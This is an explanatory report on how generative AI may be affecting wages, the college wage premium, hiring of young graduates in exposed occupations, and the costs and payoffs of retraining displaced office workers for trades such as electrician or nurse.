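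A worker's advantage can also become more valuable even as it shrinks, if AI lets each person handle more work. Suppose one draft contract in ten contains a serious error, and each error a reviewer misses costs the firm $1,000. A strong reviewer catches 95% of these errors and a weaker one 90%. If each reviews ten drafts a week, the strong reviewer saves the firm an extra $50 a week. Now suppose AI raises the number of drafts to 100 each and helps the weaker reviewer catch 93%. The gap between them has narrowed from five percentage points to two, but the strong reviewer now saves the firm an extra $200 a week. An employer would have reason to pay a larger premium for the better reviewer.

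This depends on people still reviewing the drafts and on demand for ten times as many contracts. If the firm still needs only ten a week, the narrower gap is worth just $20. The gap would be worth nothing if a model caught every error.

Clients with a lot at stake, such as a company that could lose a billion-dollar patent case, may pay much more for a slightly better lawyer. For ordinary work, a cheaper lawyer with AI may be good enough. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that law firms with lower revenue per lawyer report integrating AI more thoroughly, which could help them compete with expensive firms. But since 2022, demand has not fallen faster in the legal specialties where AI performs better on tests. The paper suggests that AI may improve individual tasks before it makes complex legal work much cheaper for clients to do themselves.

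Pay can also become more equal because strong workers earn less, even if weak workers earn no more. *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives ride-hailing as an example of technology that removes the need for expertise while people keep doing the work. Once an app finds the route, a driver who knows every street has little advantage over a newcomer. Pay may become more equal among drivers but fall further behind pay in other occupations.

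Experiments also can't show what happens to prices. Professional translators earned 16% more per minute when they used more advanced models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, but the price of a translation in an experiment doesn't drop when the translator gets faster. In a real market, clients can offer less once they know that everyone works faster, and demand for freelance translators or their earnings have generally fallen.

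Over a longer period, pay also depends on which careers people choose. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models young workers who choose their first jobs partly for what they will learn there. A financial analyst, for example, may be training to become a financial manager. When AI automates a job, young people in the model can start in a different one, so exposure to automation affects relative wages less than it otherwise would.

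If fewer people start as analysts, or if those who do learn less because a language model does the difficult parts, experienced managers could become scarcer and better paid, even though juniors' drafts now look as good as seniors'. But in the economic model, automating one occupation can also lead to more automation further up the career ladder. Firms that struggle to find experienced managers would have more reason to automate part of the managers' work.

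## What has happened to graduate pay and hiring since 2022

American graduates have lost part of their pay advantage since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the college wage premium fell from 0.626 log points in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. In percentage terms, graduates went from earning about 87% more an hour than people without a bachelor's degree to about 78% more. The estimates use the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

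The college wage premium is still far above the 51% of 1979, but it has fallen back to its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, graduates earned about 2% less an hour in 2026 than in 2022, the first fall of this kind in the series, which starts in 1979. Other workers' pay rose about 3.3%. In log points, graduates lost 0.020 and everyone else gained 0.032, so about three-fifths of the narrowing came from raises for people without degrees.

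Azar and his co-authors used the supply-and-demand equation to ask whether a growing number of graduates could explain the fall. For changes over time, the equation becomes:

change in relative demand = σ × change in premium + change in ln(relative supply)

If σ is 2, the first term is 2 × −0.051, or −0.102. Relative supply would have had to grow by about 11% in four years to explain the whole fall on its own. Azar and his co-authors conclude that supply grew too slowly for that and that relative demand for graduates fell every year. They find no other multi-year fall in a series that starts in 1914.

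However, relative demand in this sense includes much more than technology. If a state raises its minimum wage and waiters earn more, this can appear in the equation as weaker demand for graduates.

### How much of the fall AI could account for

To estimate AI's part, Azar and his co-authors combined two numbers. One is the difference in exposure to language models between graduates' jobs and other people's. On the scale from 0 to 1 developed by Eloundou and colleagues, graduates' occupations averaged 0.473 in 2022 and other workers' averaged 0.302. The other number is how much more slowly pay grew in exposed occupations. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure went with wages 0.086 log points lower than the 2022 pattern would imply. The calculation is:

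- exposure gap: 0.473 − 0.302 = 0.171
- effect on the premium: 0.171 × 0.086 = 0.0147, or about 0.015
- share of the fall: 0.0147 ÷ 0.051 = about 29%

The abstract gives 28%, presumably because it uses unrounded figures.

The authors call their results noncausal. Language models weren't randomly assigned to occupations, so the 0.086 includes anything else that slowed pay in offices or raised it in kitchens and on building sites after 2022. If a third of it had other causes, AI's share of the fall would drop from 29% to 19%. But the calculation also leaves out changes within occupations. If AI helped paralegals without degrees catch up with those who have them, the premium would shrink, and a comparison between occupations wouldn't detect it.

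Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves more than 70% of the fall unexplained. Cowen had predicted that educated people would lose earnings and status to AI, but when he posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, he wrote, without giving a reason, that he doesn't see AI as driving these changes.

Some economists expected the premium to fall even without AI. The Cleveland Fed (2025) estimated that technology since 2000 had favoured neither graduates nor other workers, and projected that the premium would fall as the share of graduates kept growing. This explains a slow decline in the premium better than it explains a drop in relative demand. The Cleveland estimates also assume that employers can replace graduates fairly easily, which means a higher σ in the equation above. That makes the drop in demand since 2022 larger and leaves more to explain.

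In Hassan and colleagues' model, slower invention began to reduce the premium in the 2010s. But their forecast implies a fall of only about 0.125 log points over more than half a century. At an even pace, that would be less than 0.01 log points in four years, under a fifth of the actual fall.

### Pay in exposed occupations

In a separate paper, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compare occupations within industries that employ many office workers, such as finance, information and professional services. They use official wage statistics for 431 occupations and data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements. The table shows how much pay fell after ChatGPT's release in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure, relative to those at the 10th:

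| Measure of pay | Latest data | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all workers | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job advertisements | June 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions | June 2026 | −10.8% |

Pay for new positions would probably respond first, since employers rarely cut existing employees' salaries. But Revelio partly estimates starting pay from salary websites, visa applications and other sources, so the figure from advertisements is a more direct measure.

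Starting pay fell most for junior positions, by about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and no clear change for senior ones. Workers over 40 in junior positions lost pay too, which suggests that the level of the job matters more than the worker's age. This fits Furman's view that AI can replace a junior analyst more easily than the person in charge. The overall fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any of the three levels, which may be because the mix of new positions also changed or because the samples differ.

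The number of jobs in exposed occupations didn't detectably change, but workers in them became less likely to change jobs. The share who went straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to less exposed workers, nearly 29% below its earlier level. The share who left for long spells without work didn't rise to match. Workers in highly exposed occupations also became less likely to leave over low pay. Azar and colleagues infer that these workers have fewer good alternatives, which lets employers pay them less. If so, a market researcher could lose pay without becoming less productive.

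These comparisons are stronger than those behind the 28% estimate. They are between occupations within the same firm and year, or within the same industry, so a rise in interest rates that hurts a whole firm can't produce the result. They also adjust for how easily people can do each job from home. But they measure only relative pay, so a 4.9% gap could mean that exposed workers' pay fell or that it grew more slowly than other workers' pay.

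### The returns to schooling and experience

If language models make codified knowledge easier to obtain, an extra year of school should raise pay by less than before, even among people in the same occupation. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero tested this in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), using 655,919 pay records from the Current Population Survey covering 2018 to June 2026. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers, including software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, including truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

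In the more exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay before ChatGPT and 6.9% afterwards, while in the less exposed occupations the premium stayed at 1.7%. The fall relative to the less exposed group was 0.0055 log points (shown as 0.55 in the paper, which uses hundredths of a log point). The premium fell once after 2022 and did not keep falling each year. The expected pay gap between two lawyers or two managers four years apart in schooling would have narrowed from about 35% to 32%.

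Their explanation treats what a worker learned at school and what a model supplies as one pool of codified knowledge. In the model's simplest form:

return to a year of school = λ × θ × h

λ is how much codified knowledge a year of school adds, in proportional terms. θ is how much output depends on codified knowledge, and h is the share of that knowledge that comes from the worker. If λ and θ stay the same, a 7% fall in the return means that h fell by 7%. Starting from a worker who supplied everything, a language model would now supply about one unit for every 13 from the worker. An educated worker can lose part of the premium this way while producing more than before.

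The pay gain from one more year of work rose by about 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers, didn't change at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 points at 25 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that practical judgment became more valuable, while experience with older tools and routines lost value. But employers who hire fewer young people may choose better ones, and that alone could raise early-career pay. The early gain is also much weaker with the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, while the estimated fall in the return to schooling changes less, from 0.55 to 0.42.

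The timing of the drop is a reason for caution about the schooling result. The drop was largest, 0.91 on the paper's scale, in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when most firms had barely begun to use language models. In later years it varied but did not grow steadily, even though the technology improved and spread.

The other problem is that the Census Bureau hides the exact pay of very high earners in the survey, and it changed how it does so in April 2023. This affects 11.5% of the records in exposed occupations but only 0.7% in the others. The fall shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 when Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated the recorded values as real pay, but only to 0.53 when they applied the old limit to every year. The second method is more convincing because it treats both periods alike. Absawy (2026), who also combined this survey with exposure scores, found a rising premium for education.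 Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that the change in recording can produce such a rise.

A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' use of chatbots to official pay records and ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1%. That average could hide gains for some workers and losses for others, but the result is still evidence against a large early loss of pay among people who use these tools.

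### Beijing and freelance writers

The largest reported wage losses come from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* uses about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and compares neighbourhoods by how exposed their 2018 jobs were to generative AI. After 2022, advertised pay fell about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure. The estimated fall was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer clearly different from zero.

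Language models are unlikely to have caused all of this. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening its rules for technology companies. Pandemic restrictions then ended and the property market slumped. The study adjusts for these shocks, but two earlier years of data are too few to establish that exposed and unexposed neighbourhoods would otherwise have followed the same trend.

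Freelance markets give more direct evidence about writing, because a client can offer less, or hire nobody, on the next job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds that demand or earnings have generally fallen, based on four studies published between 2023 and 2025, before the latest models. If the 5% drop in pay mentioned earlier refers to total earnings, freelancers earned about 3% less per order, because orders fell by 2%.

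These losses are in actual pay for writing, which the experiments couldn't measure. But a freelancer who earns less on a website may have taken a salaried job or found clients elsewhere. The websites also attract short, self-contained assignments, which are easier to give to a chatbot than the work of a staff writer who knows the company.

### Whether exposed jobs pay more for literacy

None of these studies measures reading ability. A graduate who leaves a shrinking occupation might still earn more in a new one for reading well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Foundational Skills of Israeli Workers* (Debowy, Epstein and Weiss, 2026), a paper from the Taub Center in Jerusalem, examined this possibility using Israeli results from the OECD's adult skills survey.

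Workers in occupations exposed to AI scored 270 in literacy on average, compared with 243 for other workers, and earned about 30% more an hour. But Debowy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how much employers paid for literacy. They conclude that demand for basic skills is unlikely to fall much even if AI replaces workers in exposed jobs, because those workers could earn a similar return on their skills elsewhere. They expect these skills to become more important as AI makes the economy more productive.

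This is the strongest evidence so far that the return to tested literacy could survive a fall in demand for office work, but it is not very precise. In the main estimate, a 10% higher literacy score raises pay by 4.3 percentage points more in exposed occupations than in others, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.4 to 10. That interval includes zero, but the sample is small, so the returns may still differ. The return is higher in exposed occupations in all ten estimates, which cover several skills and methods.

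The data also date from 2022 and 2023, so the paper projects what would happen if workers moved rather than measuring what AI did to their pay. It assumes other employers would keep paying as much for literacy. If a nurse or shop manager can ask a model to summarise a long document, reading well might lose value in those jobs too.

### Fewer first jobs

The clearest change in hiring affects people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). In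 July 2025 the gap was 15%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Employers mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay did not fall enough to account for the adjustment. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Azar and colleagues, who found lower pay and no detectable change in employment. Part of the difference may be that people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's workers, so a large drop in their hiring hardly affects total employment. Advertised pay can also fall before the pay of current employees does, but Azar and colleagues find a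 fall in median pay as well, so these explanations do not resolve the conflict.

The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's language model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth among the youngest workers. More use of the model to work together on tasks was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

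Differences in education are a more serious difficulty in isolating the effect of language models. Before any adjustments, young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap was about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. If language models are shrinking graduate employment, adjusting for education removes part of their effect. But employers may want fewer graduates for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against a slump confined to graduates.

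The ADP data also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Government records still support the general pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Their employment there was 12% lower two and a half years later, after statistical adjustments. Government records cover employers much more completely than ADP's, but they show a worker's industry and not the job, so a fall in hiring at law firms, for example, could involve receptionists as well as junior lawyers.

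### Graduates of exposed majors

Studies that group people by occupation miss graduates who wanted an office job but ended up working in a café. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), therefore groups people by what they studied. For graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%.

Hill (2026) explains in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the researchers linked degree records to employment and pay records. They gave each major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates used to enter, sorted majors into ten groups and compared successive graduating classes. They counted graduates as employed if they had any job in the quarter after graduation. Some of the loss in earnings came from graduates working less often in information and professional services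 and more often in shops, hotels and restaurants.

The differences shrank over time but didn't disappear within the period studied. Graduates from these years changed jobs more often, perhaps because they had at first accepted jobs that suited them poorly. The loss might be a bad start rather than a permanently lower premium, although a slow start can delay the experience that leads to better jobs.

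The design follows graduates wherever they go, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other things that hurt the same majors. Hill notes that the most exposed group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT's release. By then, the technology companies that hired many of these graduates had started cutting back.

Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* further complicates the finding by showing that the share of young graduates with AI-exposed degrees who enter the most common occupations for those degrees has changed little. Both findings could be true, because graduates can work in a different industry but the same occupation. A computer science graduate who writes software for a supermarket chain works in retail but is still a programmer. They may earn less than they would at a technology company, but they are still doing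 skilled work.

### The information sector, Israel and Denmark

The American information sector, which some economists consider especially exposed to AI, has lost jobs recently. But it employs only 2.3% of young college graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, so even large losses there would explain little of the weakness in their hiring.

Those losses don't necessarily conflict with the 4% growth in exposed jobs in the ADP data, since many exposed jobs are in other industries. The ADP figure may also overstate growth across the whole economy, because the study follows firms that stayed in business and remained ADP clients throughout, and employment at these firms grew faster than in national statistics.

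According to Debowy and colleagues, more than a third of businesses in Israel use generative AI, and it has begun to affect demand for workers in occupations where it can do much of the work.

In Denmark, by contrast, a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found that chatbots had no average effect on recorded hours of work, although they had spread widely and changed people's tasks. That average could still hide a fall in hiring among the youngest workers.

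### Interest rates, technology firms and raises for low-paid workers

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as language models arrived. Expensive credit reduces hiring at firms that borrow to expand, and this effect may be stronger in occupations exposed to AI. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid initial drop in hiring.

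Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap among young workers when they compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates probably contributed to the early decline, but they explain little of what happened in 2025 and 2026.

The correction in technology hiring is harder to dismiss, but it explains the losses of computer science graduates better than those of exposed workers in general. High-tech industries expanded unusually fast in the early 2020s and then softened, according to the Economic Policy Institute. They employ about one in ten college workers, so a slump there could noticeably affect graduates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also still find a fall in the return to schooling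 when they leave out computer and mathematical jobs, of 0.49 instead of 0.55.

New graduates are also hurt when employers hire less, because they don't already have a job. In the ADP data, hiring and departures have fallen across all age groups since 2022. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Economic Policy Institute argues that AI exposure doesn't seem to be causing graduates' difficulties. It points out that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly and is still lower than in 2017.

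A general slump in hiring could explain much of the rise in new graduates' unemployment. It explains less well why young Americans' employment has kept growing in less exposed jobs, or why the losses are largest where people hand whole tasks to a model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that young workers in exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline isn't just the reversal of a temporary boom.

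Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might separate these causes better. But firms choose whether to adopt, and early adopters may already have been growing faster or planning to hire fewer juniors. Their competitors may also change their hiring in response, so hiring at firms without AI wouldn't show what would have happened without the technology.

The premium fell partly because people without degrees got raises, which none of these explanations for weak hiring accounts for. If their pay had only kept up with inflation, the premium would have fallen to about 83% (0.606 log points) instead of 78%. Katz finds that American wage inequality had been narrowing modestly for about a decade by 2025, so this narrowing began before language models. He lists technology, schooling, immigration, trade, unions and minimum wages among the things that shape pay gaps.

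These raises could also inflate the estimate of AI's effect. Waiters, cleaners and building labourers have low exposure scores, so if a shortage of such workers raises their wages, pay will seem to have grown more slowly in exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their study of occupations by looking only at industries with many office workers, where they still find lower relative pay. The 28% estimate compares a much wider range of workers, so part of it may reflect raises for workers such as waiters rather than an effect of AI.

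## What moving to less exposed work would require

People whose office jobs disappear or start to pay less could move to work that language models can't do. Much of that work pays less than office work, and the better-paid jobs take years to enter. Whether the move is worth it depends mostly on a person's age and what they would earn without retraining.

### Which less exposed jobs pay well

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) compares American occupations using exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed quarter of workers have jobs that score at least 46%. Financial analysts score 50%, legal secretaries 75%, and interpreters and translators 82%. Electricians, firefighters and childcare workers have low scores. Nurses are a less clear case because they spend part of the day recording patients' histories and planning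 their care, but also give medicines, lift patients and watch for changes in their condition.

Pay in these jobs varies enormously:

| Occupation | Median yearly pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $97,550 |
| Electricians | $63,190 |
| All workers | $50,980 |
| Home health and personal care aides | $35,800 |
| Fast-food and counter workers | $31,200 |

These are all government figures. Those for electricians and all workers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, the one for nurses from Becker's Hospital Review, and the other two from Wagedex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay* (2026). Cleaning pays about as little as care work. Hotel and household cleaners averaged $36,180 in May 2024, and janitors $37,460, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

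Many care workers earn even less than the table suggests because they work part-time. The median care worker earns just under $26,000 a year, according to the *DCW Key Facts Report 2025* (2025) from PHI, an organisation that studies care jobs. More than a third of care workers live in households with incomes below twice the poverty line.

Electricians and nurses earn more than care aides largely because their jobs require long training. Care aides usually need only short training on the job. An office worker can therefore move quickly into low-paid work, as some recent graduates have done in shops and restaurants, but needs years to train for the better-paid jobs.

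### How to become an electrician or a nurse

An American electrician needs a high-school diploma and usually a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Each year includes about 2,000 hours of paid work and some classroom teaching. Most states then require a licence and a test on the electrical code. Apprentices start at 40–50% of a qualified electrician's pay and reach 75–85% by the fourth year, according to ResumeGeni's *Electrician Salary* (2026). Durable Careers, a careers website, gives slightly higher figures for a union apprenticeship, which charges no tuition.

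Registered nurses need a nursing qualification, which includes supervised work with patients, and must pass a licensing exam. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, bachelor's and associate's degrees in nursing typically take four years, and hospital diplomas two or three. People with a degree in another subject can take an accelerated programme. Nursing students generally pay tuition instead of earning a wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that about 62% of nursing jobs required an associate's degree in 2025 and 38% a bachelor's.

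The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings a year for electricians and 189,100 for nurses. Most of these arise because someone retires or changes occupation, and there may be fewer training places than openings. The bureau's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* projects 765,800 openings a year, more than ten times as many as for electricians. About 34.7 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of jobs, by Manning and Aguirre's latest count. If 1% of them became electricians, they would fill every opening for nearly five years.

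Both routes also require the skills whose premium is in doubt. Apprentice electricians study mathematics, blueprint reading, electrical theory and the electrical code. Sharon Bonney, who heads a coalition of adult-education programmes, told Axios, in *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce*, that these programmes often see people who want better jobs but lack the reading or mathematics to enter an apprenticeship. So reading well could keep some of its value as a way into the trades, even if employers stop paying extra for people who can write reports. That value would appear in electricians' wages, where it would be easy to mistake for a premium on manual skill.

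### When an analyst would gain from retraining

Suppose a 40-year-old analyst who earns $75,000 a year considers becoming an electrician, which would require $5,000 for tools, books and fees. Both figures are invented. A qualified electrician earns $63,000, close to the national median. The five-year apprenticeship pays 50% of that wage in the first year and 10 percentage points more each year after, for a total of 3.5 × $63,000, or $220,500. Pay otherwise rises only with inflation.

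If the analyst's job is safe, retraining never recovers its cost. It costs $159,500 by age 45 ($375,000 in lost salary plus $5,000, minus $220,500 in apprentice pay) and another $12,000 a year after that. If the salary fell by 5%, about the drop in median pay that Azar and colleagues found in exposed occupations, the analyst would earn $71,250, which is still more than they would earn after retraining.

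The calculation changes if the analyst has lost the job and can only find a worse one. The number of years after qualifying until the analyst breaks even is:

(5 × other pay + $5,000 − $220,500) ÷ ($63,000 − other pay)

Other pay is what the analyst would earn each year without retraining. If it is $50,000, the training costs $34,500 and then brings in an extra $13,000 a year, so the analyst breaks even about 2.7 years after qualifying, at 47. The table shows the break-even age for people who start at 25, 40 or 55:

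| Yearly pay without retraining | Start at 25 | Start at 40 | Start at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | never | never | never |
| $60,000 | 58 | 73 | 88 |
| $50,000 | 32 | 47 | 62 |
| $40,000 | 29 | 44 | 59 |

(In the $40,000 row people break even before they finish the apprenticeship, so those ages come from adding up the years one by one.)

The $60,000 row may be the most realistic for a graduate. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimate by Braga that graduates who lose their jobs take a pay cut of about 20%, which would reduce a $75,000 salary to about $60,000. A 40-year-old graduate in that row would retire before retraining paid off.

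People who start younger gain more in total, even when everyone breaks even after the same number of years. In the $50,000 row, someone who works until 67 gains about $446,500 by starting at 25, $251,500 by starting at 40 and $56,500 by starting at 55. The 55-year-old may not be able to work until 67, because electricians spend long periods standing and kneeling, and may lift components weighing up to 50 pounds. If they have to stop at 62, they lose $8,500 by retraining.

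These results depend heavily on what electricians earn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that official pay figures for the trades mix apprentices with fully trained workers, so a qualified electrician probably earns more than the median. If qualified pay is $70,000 and apprentice pay rises in proportion, the 40-year-old in the $60,000 row breaks even at age 51 instead of 73. The 40-year-old with a safe $75,000 job still never breaks even.

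Nursing costs more at the start but could pay off even for an analyst who would otherwise keep their job. Suppose an accelerated programme takes two years and costs $40,000, both invented figures. With $150,000 in lost salary, the total cost is $190,000. A nurse on the median wage earns $22,550 a year more than the analyst did, and would recover that cost after about 8.4 years of work, at age 50. New nurses usually earn less than the median, so breaking even would take longer. An analyst who needs to take science courses first would also lose more salary.

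### What people lose when they lose a job

The example assumes the analyst finds other work immediately. In a 1993 study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms with similar workers who stayed employed. Those who left had lasting losses of about a quarter of their former earnings each year. Manning and Aguirre review later research that also shows losses lasting more than a decade, along with unstable incomes for 15–20 years and higher mortality.

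Job loss generally hurts older workers more than younger ones. In one study, older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings. In another, Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44. Young people recover better, but not always fully. Young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and still earned 9.1% less five years later.

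Studies disagree about whether more educated workers lose more pay when they change employers. Braga estimates that graduates lose 20%, compared with only 3% for people who didn't finish high school, probably because graduates had more skills that were useful only to their old employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among more educated workers, but Sweden's labour market is very different from the one Braga studied. A graduate who loses 20% may also still earn much more than a dropout who loses 3%.

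Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to jobs demanding less skill never caught up. This is a reason to doubt that a displaced copywriter should take the first care or cleaning job available, although someone without savings may have no choice.

### What retraining programmes have achieved

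Randomised trials give the least encouraging evidence. In the largest recent American trial, which began in 2011, 28 local areas randomly assigned jobseekers to basic help, basic help plus individual counselling, or both plus money for training. Counselling raised earnings, but the offer of training money added no measurable gain over the first 30 months. Many people without the offer found other ways to train, so the groups differed less in training than intended. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report that evaluations covering a longer period don't show improvement either.

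Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, found larger effects. Government investigators decide which groups of laid-off workers qualify, and some approve more applications than others. Since applicants don't choose their investigator, Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had faded by the end. The programme also paid benefits during training, so the result doesn't only reflect what people learned.

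Programmes built around one industry, such as healthcare or IT, have done better still. Katz and three colleagues reviewed several randomised trials and found that these programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the most successful cases. The programmes teach skills that local employers say they need. They also screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a scheme open to everyone might not do as well. They mostly served low-paid workers, who may still earn much less than an analyst even after a rise of a third.

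Few people get training of this kind. Jacobs and Canedy analysed 23 million records for 2017 to 2023 from the main federal programme, set up by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. About 5% of participants received formal training. The rest got lighter help such as job matching and careers advice. The programme gives out about 200,000 training vouchers a year at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. Participants must choose from more than 75,000 courses without data that would let them compare results. Apprenticeships had the best outcomes but made up 2% of training in 2023–24.

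Jacobs and Canedy scored each participant's outcome from −1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median was 0.01, which is almost no change. About 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Among people who received training, more than three-quarters earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work.

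Even where pay rose, the training may have contributed little. People often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and earnings tend to recover anyway. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants, which left them more room to improve. The records also leave out anyone without a recorded job and wage after the programme, so the true results are probably worse.

The most common job after training was lorry driving, at 16% of trainees, followed by nursing at 5%. Lorry driving has little exposure to language models but is an obvious candidate for another kind of automation. Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work instead of exposure to AI because they were studying the programme's response to earlier technology. Their results are therefore better evidence of how rarely public programmes move people between fields than of how well people would adapt to AI.

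IZA World of Labor finds few good studies of whether courses for adults who read badly improve their literacy and numeracy, and even less evidence that any improvement raises their pay. Such courses may still work, but relying on them to prepare large numbers of people for apprenticeships would be risky.

### Whether workers exposed to AI can retrain

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studies the same federal programme and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It matches each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help, left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupation group, with similar exposure to AI. Caseworkers decide who gets training, so the comparison depends somewhat less on who is keenest to train, though caseworkers may pick the most promising people.

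In the first version of the study, which used records from 2012 to 2023, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more a quarter than their matched partners. The gain for trainees from less exposed jobs was somewhat larger. But trainees who aimed for another highly exposed job gained about $1,040, 29% less than the average for trainees from highly exposed jobs. Hyman and colleagues concluded that most exposed workers did better by avoiding AI than by deepening their AI skills.

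The latest version extends the data to 2024 and covers 1.9 million periods of training, according to the revised abstract. For trainees from highly exposed jobs, the gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more courses that teach skills for working with AI.

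A gain of $12,000 a year is hard to reconcile with a randomised trial that found none. The difference may come partly from the labour market in 2022, when employers were desperate for staff. The first version of the study suggests that training is worth most when employers have to consider applicants they would usually reject. If so, it would be worth much less in a slump, when displaced workers need it most. The difference may also come from matching, which can't adjust for qualities missing from the records, such as motivation. The first version follows people for only three quarters after they finish training, so it can't show whether the gains last.

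These trainees also have little in common with lawyers or consultants. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the most common highly exposed jobs among them were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The trainees had earned around $40,000 a year on average, in 2010 dollars. The main measure of exposure dates from 2017, before modern language models, and rates cashiers as highly exposed.

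The first version also ranks occupations by how often people who leave them move to better-paid work that is more exposed to AI, and classifies between 25% and 40% of occupations as "AI retrainable". Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, rank highest. This shows that many exposed jobs paid well up to 2023, but not that a paralegal who moved to one would be safe from later advances in language models.

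### Which workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre estimated which workers would cope best with losing a job, whether or not they retrained. They scored each occupation on four things: workers' savings, how closely their skills match those of other occupations (with more weight on growing ones), how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of workers under 55. They then averaged the four scores and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100.

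In the January 2026 version, marketing managers score 100 and financial analysts 99, while general office clerks score 22 and secretaries 14. Interpreters and translators score only 29, despite being among the most exposed. In the latest version, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million most exposed workers are in occupations with above-average scores. About 3.3 million workers, or 2.5% of the workforce studied, are highly exposed and have low scores, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

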